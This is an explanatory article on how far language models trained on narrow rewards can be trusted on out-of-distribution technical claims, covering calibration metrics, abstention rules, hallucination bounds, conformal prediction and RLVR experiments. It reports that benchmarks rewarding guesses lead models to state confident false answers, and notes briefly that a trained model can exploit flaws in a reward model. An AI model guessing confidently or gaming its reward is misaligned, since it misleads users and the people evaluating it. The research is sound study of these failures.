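# How far AI models trained on narrow objectives can be trusted on technical claims outside their training data

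## The question, and how reliability is measured

AI models learn from objectives that a computer can score, such as predicting the next word of a text or reaching the known answer to a mathematics problem. People also ask them technical questions that those objectives never covered. Suppose a developer rewards a language model, in the last stage of its training, only for correct final answers in mathematics. A metallurgist then asks the model whether a proposed alloy of five metals will be stable. In the thermodynamic sense, the alloy is stable if no other phase or mixture of phases with the same overall composition has a lower free energy at the same temperature and pressure. The question has a definite answer, but the mathematics rewards did not depend on getting such questions right. The model will still produce an answer, usually a fluent one with reasons, and the metallurgist has to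 decide how far to trust it.

DeepSeek trained a model close to this one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The model earned a reward when its final answer to a mathematics, coding or logic problem passed an automatic check. A second reward of equal weight covered only the format of the output, and DeepSeek put no constraint on the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek also reports strong results on graduate-level science problems but limited ones in writing and open-domain question answering, so one can't infer from a narrow reward how it will affect a model's other abilities.

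### Ways of being out of distribution

The metallurgist is asking about a technical claim, which is a statement in science, mathematics, engineering or medicine that is true or false whether or not anyone has checked it. A model's training distribution is the range of inputs its training examples came from, and how often each kind occurs. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. A question is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training distribution in subject, difficulty, form or date.

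Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe this using inputs X and correct outputs Y. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between input and correct output, P(Y|X), stays the same. Moving from two-metal to five-metal alloys would be an example, since the thermodynamics is the same. Under semantic shift (also called concept shift), P(Y|X) itself changes. If the metallurgist uses "stable" to mean that the part will not corrode in seawater, the correct answer for the same composition may be different. *Contextures* (2025) divides covariate shift into two cases. In the first, training covered every kind of question that comes up in use, but in different proportions. In the second, some questions are of kinds that training did not cover at all. A model is in a better position in the first case, where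 its training data included few five-metal alloys, than in the second, where it included none.

A question to a language model can differ from the training data in several ways. The subject may be new, as when a model rewarded on algebra is asked about metallurgy. Or the subject may be familiar but the question harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) isolates difficulty by asking models to guess a person's age at death and state their confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Shrinking the margin makes the question harder and changes nothing else, and official life tables give the true probability. The wording can also change while the content stays the same, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the usual measures of confidence don't account for this. Finally, the training data may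 be out of date, for example because somebody has since revised a phase diagram.

The last kind is the difficult one, because people cannot yet check the answers. A prediction about an alloy nobody has made is a mild example, since a laboratory can make the alloy and test it. Judging whether a long and novel theoretical argument is sound, or whether a research programme is promising, may be a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one that has no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Such tasks are difficult for the evaluators as well as the model, because the evaluators have no answer key to score it against.

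Real questions often combine several of these. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give the example of a clinician asking about a new drug in an unfamiliar group of patients. They also argue that "out-of-distribution" must be defined relative to a reference point, because a modern model is trained in several stages, each with its own distribution. The alloy question may be well inside the distribution of the first stage, which probably included metallurgy papers, but far outside that of the mathematics stage. Developers frequently don't disclose the first-stage data, so outsiders often can't tell whether a question is out-of-distribution.

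### Narrow data and narrow objectives

A narrow objective is a training target that scores one limited kind of output, such as a final answer in mathematics or a predicted protein structure. Narrow objectives and narrow training data can each occur without the other.

A specialist model, built for one scientific or medical prediction task, has a narrow objective and narrow training data. A specialist for alloys, for example, might learn from the calculated energies of known crystals to predict the energy of any other crystal. If a five-metal alloy is very different from those examples, the model has no other training to draw on. It will still return a number, without a warning unless its designers added an estimate of uncertainty.

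A language model's training starts broad, with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large and mixed body of text. Training narrows later, when rewards are introduced. This changes the metallurgist's question about the model, because the relevant knowledge may already be there. The later training may leave that knowledge alone, improve the reasoning that uses it, or change how readily the model asserts things. Four terms describe these stages.

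A base model is the model that a stage of further training starts from. The base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that had not learned from worked examples of reasoning.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes fine-tuning for specialisation as trading breadth for depth, after which a model may generalise less well to inputs far outside the target task. This description is part of a definition, not a measured result.

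In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and rewards the model for those it accepts. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. DeepSeek's version samples 16 answers to a question and gives each one the score (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The score does not depend on how confident an answer sounds.

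A reward model is trained on human preferences to score another model's answers during that model's training. Developers use one when no program can check the answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a learned score is an approximation, and that the model being trained can find flaws in it. DeepSeek-AI kept reward models out of its reasoning tasks for this reason. It did train one for general helpfulness, using 66,000 comparisons judged by an earlier DeepSeek model instead of people.

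### Whether the answer is right, and whether the confidence is

A model is reliable if its answers are right, its confidence tracks its correctness, and it abstains (declines to answer or admits ignorance) when it should. A model can do well on any one of these and badly on the others. Hallucination, the failure that worries users most, is a plausible false statement presented as fact, and it fails on all three.

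Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is only the first thing to measure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models may both be right 90% of the time, but the one whose confidence drops when it is wrong is much more useful.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the words it produces, by asking it to state a percentage, or from behaviour such as hedging and refusal. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that these signals can disagree, and that users normally see only the text. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) also separates the confidence a model gives before reasoning, which estimates its chance of solving the question at all, from the confidence it gives afterwards, which concerns its particular answer.

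Whichever signal one picks, write pᵢ for the confidence attached to answer i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and cᵢ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right:

P(c = 1 | confidence = p) = p, for every value of p.

Of claims made at 80%, in other words, 80% are true. With finite data nobody can test this at every value of p, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the n answers into groups, or bins, B₁ to B_M of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

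ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in a bin, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their mean confidence. A perfect ECE is zero. The result depends somewhat on how the answers are binned. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) uses 15 bins of equal width, while Michael and colleagues use ten plus an extra one for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately, as mean confidence minus accuracy.

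The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

If answers of some kind are right with probability q and the model always gives them confidence p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so honest reporting (p = q) gives the lowest expected score. Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because some papers sum the squared errors over all the options of a multiple-choice question, which gives a scale from 0 to 2. A uniform guess among four options scores 0.75 on that version and about 0.19 on the one above.

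The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) asks something else: do right answers carry more confidence than wrong ones? It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence (s⁺) than a randomly chosen wrong one (s⁻), with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

A value of 1 means that confidence completely separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The value depends only on the order of the confidences.

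### A worked example

If a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and reports 90% confidence on every one, all the answers fall in one bin, and the ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. The Brier score is 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33. If the model instead reports 60% every time, the ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The model is then perfectly calibrated by the definition above. But in both cases every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5. From the 60% reports, the metallurgist learns that about four in ten answers are wrong but can't tell which ones.

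Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 90%, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 30%, and 15 of them are right. Its accuracy is 60%, and it is well calibrated because its confidence matches the share of right answers at each level. If it raised the two confidence levels to 99% and 95%, it would still rank its answers in the same order, but it would no longer be well calibrated.

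| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on all 100 answers | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all 100 answers | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 answers, 30% on 50 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 99% on 50 answers, 95% on 50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

This is why Finlay and colleagues report AUROC next to ECE: a model that always states its average accuracy looks excellent on ECE alone.

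The average can also hide distribution shift. Suppose 50 of the 100 questions are in mathematics and 50 are about alloys, and the model reports 60% confidence on every one. If it gets 48 of the mathematics questions and 12 of the alloy questions right, the pooled ECE is still 0, but the model is underconfident by 36 percentage points on mathematics and overconfident by 36 on alloys. Calibration depends on the questions as well as the model, so a good score on familiar questions, or on a mixture, doesn't guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

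### When to decline

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, write the simplest rule for deciding when to answer as a confidence threshold. The model answers if its confidence reaches some level τ, and otherwise abstains, checks further or passes the question on. The choice of τ depends on the penalty for errors. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ and abstaining scores 0, then answering at confidence p has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p), which is positive when p is above λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 3 the threshold is 75%.

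Under this rule, of the four models in the table, the one that reports 90% and 30% answers 50 questions, gets 45 right, and scores 45 − 15 = 30. The one that always reports 60% declines every question and scores 0. Both overconfident models answer all 100 questions and score 60 − 120 = −60, even though one of them ranks its answers as well as the first model does. To abstain well, a model therefore needs both good ranking and good calibration, and it must act on the resulting confidence. Because a model may report 30% and answer anyway, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raises the penalty for wrong answers and tracks the model's decisions separately from its stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that most benchmarks set the penalty at zero by giving "I don't know" the same mark as an error. The threshold for answering is then also zero, and any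 guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on reliability outside the training distribution comes from several kinds of work. Theory can prove what is or isn't possible under stated assumptions, but a particular model may not meet them. Controlled experiments change one ingredient of training to identify causes, often in models smaller than the ones people use. Trials of training methods show whether a method improves calibration, but they are informative here only if they also test subjects left out of that training. Field tests compare specialist models with real-world measurements, one field at a time. Benchmark surveys cover many current models but only questions with known answers, and Cai and colleagues caution that good scores across many benchmark subjects don't demonstrate generalisation to unseen ones. Case reports describe real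 research claims and what checking found, usually without a count of the claims nobody reported, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does. The formulas above can't be applied to claims that nobody can yet check, because they require a known outcome. The only evidence for those claims is argument and experiments on stand-in questions whose answers the experimenters know and withhold.

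## Theory: what can be guaranteed outside the training distribution

Every theorem about learning assumes some relationship between the questions a model was trained on and the questions it is asked in use. Without such an assumption there is no guarantee, because training data alone don't determine the right answers to other questions.

### Many rules fit the same data

An invented example shows why. A metallurgist measures how much strength a steel gains when x% of an element is added, for x between 0 and 1, and scales the results so that the gain at x = 1 is 1. The straight line y = x and the curve y = 21x/(20 + x), which gradually levels off, both fit the measurements. They agree exactly at x = 0 and x = 1 and differ by at most about 0.012 in between. If the measurements scatter by 0.05, a few dozen of them can't distinguish the line from the curve.

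| Addition (%) | Line | Curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 4.20 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 7.00 |
| 20 | 20.00 | 10.50 |

Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification: many functions fit the training data equally well but give different predictions elsewhere. Testing on held-back measurements doesn't help if they also come from the 0 to 1% range, because both functions pass. Choosing between them requires something other than the data, such as a preference built into the learning method (a linear regression can only return a line) or outside knowledge like the physics of how steel hardens.

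Rewards can also fail to determine which procedure a model learns. RLVR on competition mathematics might produce a general procedure for checking each step of an argument, or one that works only on competition problems. Both earn the same reward if they reach the same final answers, and they may first give different results on a metallurgy question.

### A bound on error under shift

The standard theoretical result on this problem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. It concerns yes/no questions. Call the training distribution S, for source, and the distribution in use T, for target. For any model h in a family H of candidate models,

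err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + D + J

Here err_S(h) and err_T(h) are the model's error rates on the source and on the target. D measures how much the two distributions differ, using the models in the family H. Any two models in H disagree at some rate on source questions and at some rate on target questions, and D is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. Ben-David and colleagues write this term as half of a distance, ½d_HΔH. J is the best joint error, which is the smallest value of err_S(h′) + err_T(h′) that any single model h′ in H achieves.

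To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves J. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so err_T(h) is at most err_T(h*) plus their disagreement rate on the target. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus D. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most err_S(h) + err_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

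A developer can estimate err_S(h) from an ordinary labelled test. Estimating D requires no labels, because the developer can count disagreements between two models without knowing which is right. But J depends on err_T(h′), an error rate on target questions, which the developer can't compute without correct answers to some of them. With those answers, the developer could measure err_T(h) directly and wouldn't need the bound.

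The steel example shows that this isn't a defect of the proof. If the question is whether an addition of x% gives a gain above 8, the line and the curve both give "no" for every x between 0 and 1%. At 10%, the line gives "yes" and the curve gives "no". If every question in use concerns a 10% addition, the line and the curve disagree on all of them.

- If the family contains only the line, there is no pair of models to disagree and D is 0. J is 0 if the steel really follows the line and 1 if it follows the curve.
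- If the family contains both, J is 0 either way, because one of the two is right everywhere. But they never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target, so D is 1, and the bound becomes "the error rate is at most 100%".

With a small family of models, the uncertainty stays in J, where it can't be measured from the data. A large family moves it to D, where it can be measured but makes the bound useless. Modern neural networks are a large family, flexible enough that some pair of them will agree on the training questions and disagree on almost any noticeably different set. A useless upper bound doesn't mean that the model will fail, though, and the line might still be right.

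### Why a pretrained model makes errors

The domain-adaptation bound is an upper bound on error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound for language models, which applies even when the model is asked questions from the training distribution.

They divide all plausible strings of text into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training text contains no errors. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a string it generates falls in E. They compare generation with a simpler task that they call Is-It-Valid. Mix valid strings from the training distribution and randomly chosen errors in equal proportions, and label each string as valid or not. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task: accept a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject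 it otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of strings that this classifier gets wrong. Then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

A model that can't tell valid statements from errors will generate errors at roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements. The term |V|/|E|, the number of valid responses divided by the number of errors, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a birthday, there are two valid responses (the correct date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so the term is about 0.005.

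The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single probability threshold, 1/|E|. It is the gap between the share of the training text and the share of the model's own output made up of strings to which the model gives a probability above that threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the gap were large, multiplying the probabilities of all those strings by a constant (and rescaling the rest to match) would lower the training loss. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small δ is a weaker condition than a low ECE, since it concerns only one threshold.

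The bound follows from counting the classifier's mistakes. Twice its error rate is the share of all errors that it accepts plus the share of valid training text that it rejects. The model generates each accepted error with probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted can't exceed the probability that the model generates one of them. The probability that the model generates a rejected string is within δ of the share of training text that is rejected. At most |V| of the rejected strings are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability and errors account for the rest.

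Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model of this sort that never errs must have a large δ. For example, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output looks nothing like the training text. The theorem therefore ties errors to the pretraining objective, which rewards matching the distribution of text. It does not establish what later training can do about these errors.

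### Facts seen once

The bound becomes a number for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing a thousand birthdays tells one nothing about the next. Let N be the number of training examples, and let sr, the singleton rate, be the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once. Kalai and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 99%, any learning method will produce a model with

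err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Their plain version is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, one should expect a base model to give wrong birthdays at least 20% of the time.

The correction terms can lower the guaranteed minimum error rate well below the singleton rate. With a million training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, the √N term alone subtracts 11.8 percentage points, and the guaranteed minimum is under 8%. With a hundred million examples, the minimum is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that this bound is close to the best possible, because some efficient method reaches an error rate barely above the singleton rate while keeping δ at zero.

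The singleton rate enters the argument through an estimator that Alan Turing devised, which uses the share of observations seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a corpus are of people whose birthdays appear only once, then about 20% of further mentions would be of people whose birthdays the corpus never gave. The supplement to the version of the paper published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives the full proof. The training data contain nothing about the answers to unseen questions, so the proof can treat those answers as drawn at random after training has finished. On unseen questions the Is-It-Valid classifier then errs half the time on average, whatever the model is. Twice one half is 1, so the whole unseen share counts toward the error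 rate.

How much of this carries over to technical claims depends on whether the claims follow a pattern. A sample's catalogue number is as arbitrary as a birthday, but the stability of a five-metal alloy follows from thermodynamics. A model that had learned enough of the pattern could answer correctly about alloys that no text mentions, so the singleton result sets no minimum error rate for such questions.

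A different part of the theory, which Kalai and colleagues call "poor models", applies to them. If no setting of a model's parameters makes a good Is-It-Valid classifier, the error rate is high however much data there is. For multiple-choice questions with C options and one right answer, it is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the error rate of the best classifier available. Their example is an older type of language model that predicts each word from only the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He" end in the same two words, so the model can't use the subject to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", and it must be wrong at least half the time.

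More capable models can avoid errors of this type. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

The paper mentions distribution shift only as a further cause of error and proves no theorem about it. Its main result assumes that the questions in use follow the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect higher error rates when it fails, which is plausible, but their formula can't give the size of the increase. The theory therefore gives the metallurgist a reason to expect some errors but no estimate of how many.

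Whether errors are inevitable depends partly on how they are defined. Kalai and colleagues cite several writers who argue that hallucination can't be eliminated, as well as theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. They respond that a system would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, similarly distinguishes accuracy, which will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, from hallucination, which a model can avoid by abstaining. The database system proves that abstention is possible, but it can't help a user whose question its database and calculator don't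 cover.

### Why models go on guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain where it is likely to be wrong, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models discourages this. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time. Under binary grading, the abstaining model scores 60, while the guessing model averages 64 and gives 36 false answers. Choosing the model with the higher score therefore favors guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still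 rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. As with the abstention threshold worked out earlier, a penalty of λ makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of λ/(1 + λ). To make that break-even point equal to a chosen confidence t, set t = λ/(1 + λ) and solve for the penalty:

λ = t/(1 − t)

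The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. Its own formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds.) At a penalty of 3, the abstaining model above still scores 60, while the guessing model's expected score is 64 − 3 × 36 = −44.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, already used in some national examinations and some tests of hallucination. One of two changes that Kalai and colleagues want is an open rubric, in which the instructions for each question state the threshold t and the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores higher under a heavy penalty and a bold model under a light one, and there is no way to say which is better. With an open rubric, the best strategy at every threshold is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds t and otherwise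 abstain, which they call behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check it by varying t and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a percentage.

The other change is to put such rubrics into the mainstream benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues think that even good separate hallucination tests will have little effect as long as most of the scores that developers compete on still reward guessing.

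The argument that guessing maximises a benchmark score is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in deployed models comes from developers chasing such scores. A survey of ten benchmarks can't establish this either. That would require experiments that change the reward and measure the result. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme is simplified. It treats all errors as equally bad, has no place for hedged or partly right answers, and can't judge a question whose meaning depends on something the user left out. Adding a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since binary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

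The rubric makes honest abstention the best policy for a model whose confidence is accurate, but nothing in the scoring rule makes that confidence accurate on subjects the test didn't include. A model that assigns 90% confidence to its alloy answers but is right on 30% of them will answer at t = 0.75 and score an average of 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8 per question. If the benchmark contains alloy questions, training against it could correct this overconfidence, but otherwise the low score goes unnoticed.

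### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee does not depend on the model's confidence being accurate.

For a multiple-choice question, the method starts with a set of reference questions with known answers, say 99 (the literature calls them calibration data). It scores each question as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new question, the method scores each option as 1 minus the probability the model gives it, and returns every option that scores at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, the method returns every option with a probability of at least 0.4.

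The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 questions is equally probable. This holds if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 others. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so with a probability of 90% it is among the lowest 90 and the right answer is in the set. The guarantee requires no assumption about the model. A bad model produces large sets, from which the user can see that it can't narrow the answer down.

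The coverage guarantee is an average over questions. If a quarter of the questions are hard, a method with 90% coverage may include the right answer for all of the easy questions but only 60% of the hard ones. The guarantee also requires the new questions to be exchangeable with the reference questions. Suppose the 99 reference questions are about mathematics and the new ones are about alloys. The threshold stays at 0.6, but the model may give the right answer a probability of 0.4 or more on only 70% of the alloy questions. Coverage is then 70%, and a user can't tell this from the output.

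### What reweighting repairs

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, try to restore the guarantee under domain shift (distribution shift between subjects). They start from a method they credit to Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), which gives each reference question a weight r(x), equal to how common such a question is in the new domain divided by how common it is in the old one. Reference questions that resemble the new domain then count for more in setting the threshold. The new question also gets a weight, which the method places on an infinitely bad score as a precaution, because the question's true score is unknown. This restores the 90% guarantee exactly if the weights are right and the shift is a covariate shift, so that the same question still has the same right answer.

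Suppose half the questions in use are about two-metal alloys and half are about five-metal alloys, but only 9 of the 99 reference questions are about five-metal alloys. Each five-metal reference question then gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ (9/99) = 5.5, and each two-metal one gets a weight of 0.55. The reference weights add up to 99. For a new five-metal question, the infinite score carries 5.5/(99 + 5.5), or 5.3%, of the total weight. This is less than the 10% miss rate the guarantee allows, so the threshold is finite and the method works.

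If only 3 of the 99 are about five-metal alloys, the weight of a five-metal question rises to 16.5 and the share on the infinite score to 14.3%. The threshold is then infinite, so the set contains every possible answer. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless to the metallurgist. If none of the 99 are about five-metal alloys, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Reweighting can correct the proportions of a sample only if the sample includes scores for every kind of question being asked.

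The weights are also hard to find for real prompts because nobody can list how common each possible text is. Lin and colleagues turn each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then train a classifier to tell old-domain prompts from new-domain ones. They estimate the weights from the classifier's output. This requires a batch of prompts from the new domain but no answers to them. To keep the sets from growing to include every option, they also replace the new question's weight with the largest weight among the reference questions.

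This method gives up the exact guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 90% minus a gap. The gap is a weighted average, over the reference questions, of how much the distribution of scores would change if that question's score and the new question's were swapped. It is small if questions with similar meanings tend to get similar scores. Like J in the domain-adaptation bound, the gap depends on the right answers in the new domain, so a user can't compute it.

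Lin and colleagues tested the method on a version of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 17 subjects and six options per question. They used 16 open models from families such as Llama-2, Falcon and Mistral. For each of the 272 ordered pairs of subjects, they set the threshold on one subject, with a target of 90% coverage, and tested it on the other. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and for several models it fell short on more than half. The new method raised every model's median coverage and removed much of the shortfall, while the sets grew modestly. Coverage improved most where it had been worst. They take this as evidence that the method adapts to the shift, though enlarging every set would also improve coverage most in those cases.

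These shifts are mild, because they are between school and university subjects and the question format stays the same. That matters more than the age of the models, which are old by 2026, because the method makes no assumption about the model. Lin and colleagues caution that larger sets don't make the underlying model more reliable, and that free-form answers would need a different kind of score.

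They also say their method grows more cautious when all the reference weights are low, as it should in a very unfamiliar domain, but with their default setting, low weights alone don't make it more cautious. The largest reference weight sets the precaution, so if all the weights are equally low, the precaution is equally low too, and the threshold is the same as without reweighting. In the alloy example with no five-metal reference questions, every reference weight is 0.5, and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. The method becomes more cautious when the weights are uneven, with a few reference questions carrying most of the weight. A user whose questions are all far from the reference data gets ordinary-sized sets, and the risk appears only in the gap that nobody can compute.

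### Guarantees for a particular trained model

None of these results describes how training shaped a particular network. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) come closer in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They train Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, by RLVR and compute a lower bound on its accuracy on new questions from the training distribution.

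The idea is to describe what training changed in as few bits as possible. An update to the model that takes C bits to write down, and that does well on m training questions, can't have memorised many answers if C is much smaller than m. With n sampled answers per question, and with a probability of at least 95%,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln 40) / 2m)

Zhu and colleagues' mathematics set has 456,285 questions, and they sample 64 answers to each one they test. An update of 6,000 bits (a size chosen here for illustration) would lower the guaranteed accuracy by 7.6 percentage points. An update of 2 million bits would lower it by more than 100 points, so the bound would guarantee nothing. They therefore train a teacher model in the usual way, then train a very small update to imitate it. The resulting compressed models keep 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy.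 Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is 9–51% above the base model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the compressed model's measured accuracy.

This guarantee applies to an actual model, and it rules out the possibility that the training merely stored answers. It no longer holds when the questions come from a different source. Zhu and colleagues show that labelled questions from another domain can give a new bound for that domain, which doesn't depend on the size of the update. With 1,000 such questions, a standard calculation puts the guaranteed minimum about 4 points below the measured accuracy. The method is sound, but it amounts to testing the model on the new subject, and it works only where somebody already has the answers.

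The domain-adaptation bound must allow for the worst pair of models in a family, and the conformal and RLVR guarantees hold on average over a distribution of questions. But training produces one network, and its behaviour outside the training data depends on which of the many solutions that fit that data the training process favours. The theorems are compatible with both of the conflicting experimental findings on RLVR that Zhu and colleagues note. In some studies its gains are fragile on unseen data, and in others it generalises more broadly than fine-tuning on worked examples.

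## Controlled experiments: does skill learned on a narrow task carry over?

Experimenters can directly test questions that theory leaves open. They train copies of a model that differ in one ingredient, then compare them on tasks outside the training. Comparing released models can't isolate a cause, because those models differ in many ways at once. But controlled experiments require training a model several times, so most use models that are small or old by 2026 standards.

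### Training on mathematics, testing on code and science

In *GRLO*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model much like the metallurgist's. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and used about 5,000 prompts and the same training settings. The runs differed in their prompts and rewards. Math prompts have one right answer, such as the chance that four digits arranged at random form an odd number. Web prompts also have a reference answer but cover other subjects, such as the work friction does on a dragged mass. Chat prompts are ordinary requests with no reference answer, such as a request for cheap accommodation in Hong Kong. In some runs a program checked the answers (RLVR), and in others a reward model scored them.

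The table gives the results, in per cent, of five runs after 15 passes through the prompts. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks, and the version of GPQA used here has 198 graduate-level science questions. The chat column shows how often a judge model rated the run's answers better than GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | Chat |
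| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Web | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 45.5 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

RLVR on mathematics alone raised the HumanEval score from 58.5% to 82.9%, but scores from early in training suggest that the gain did not come from better programming ability. A separate run that stopped after one pass scored only 7.3%, while the main run scored 81.1% after five. A model is unlikely to lose the ability to program and regain it so quickly. Yin and colleagues think these early scores mostly reflect how fast each run learned the expected response format.

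The format of a response can greatly change a score. Before its training, a larger model, Qwen3-8B, often wrote out the code for a line break instead of starting a new line, so its programs would not run. When Yin and colleagues converted these codes into actual line breaks before scoring, the model's score on MBPP, another programming test, rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

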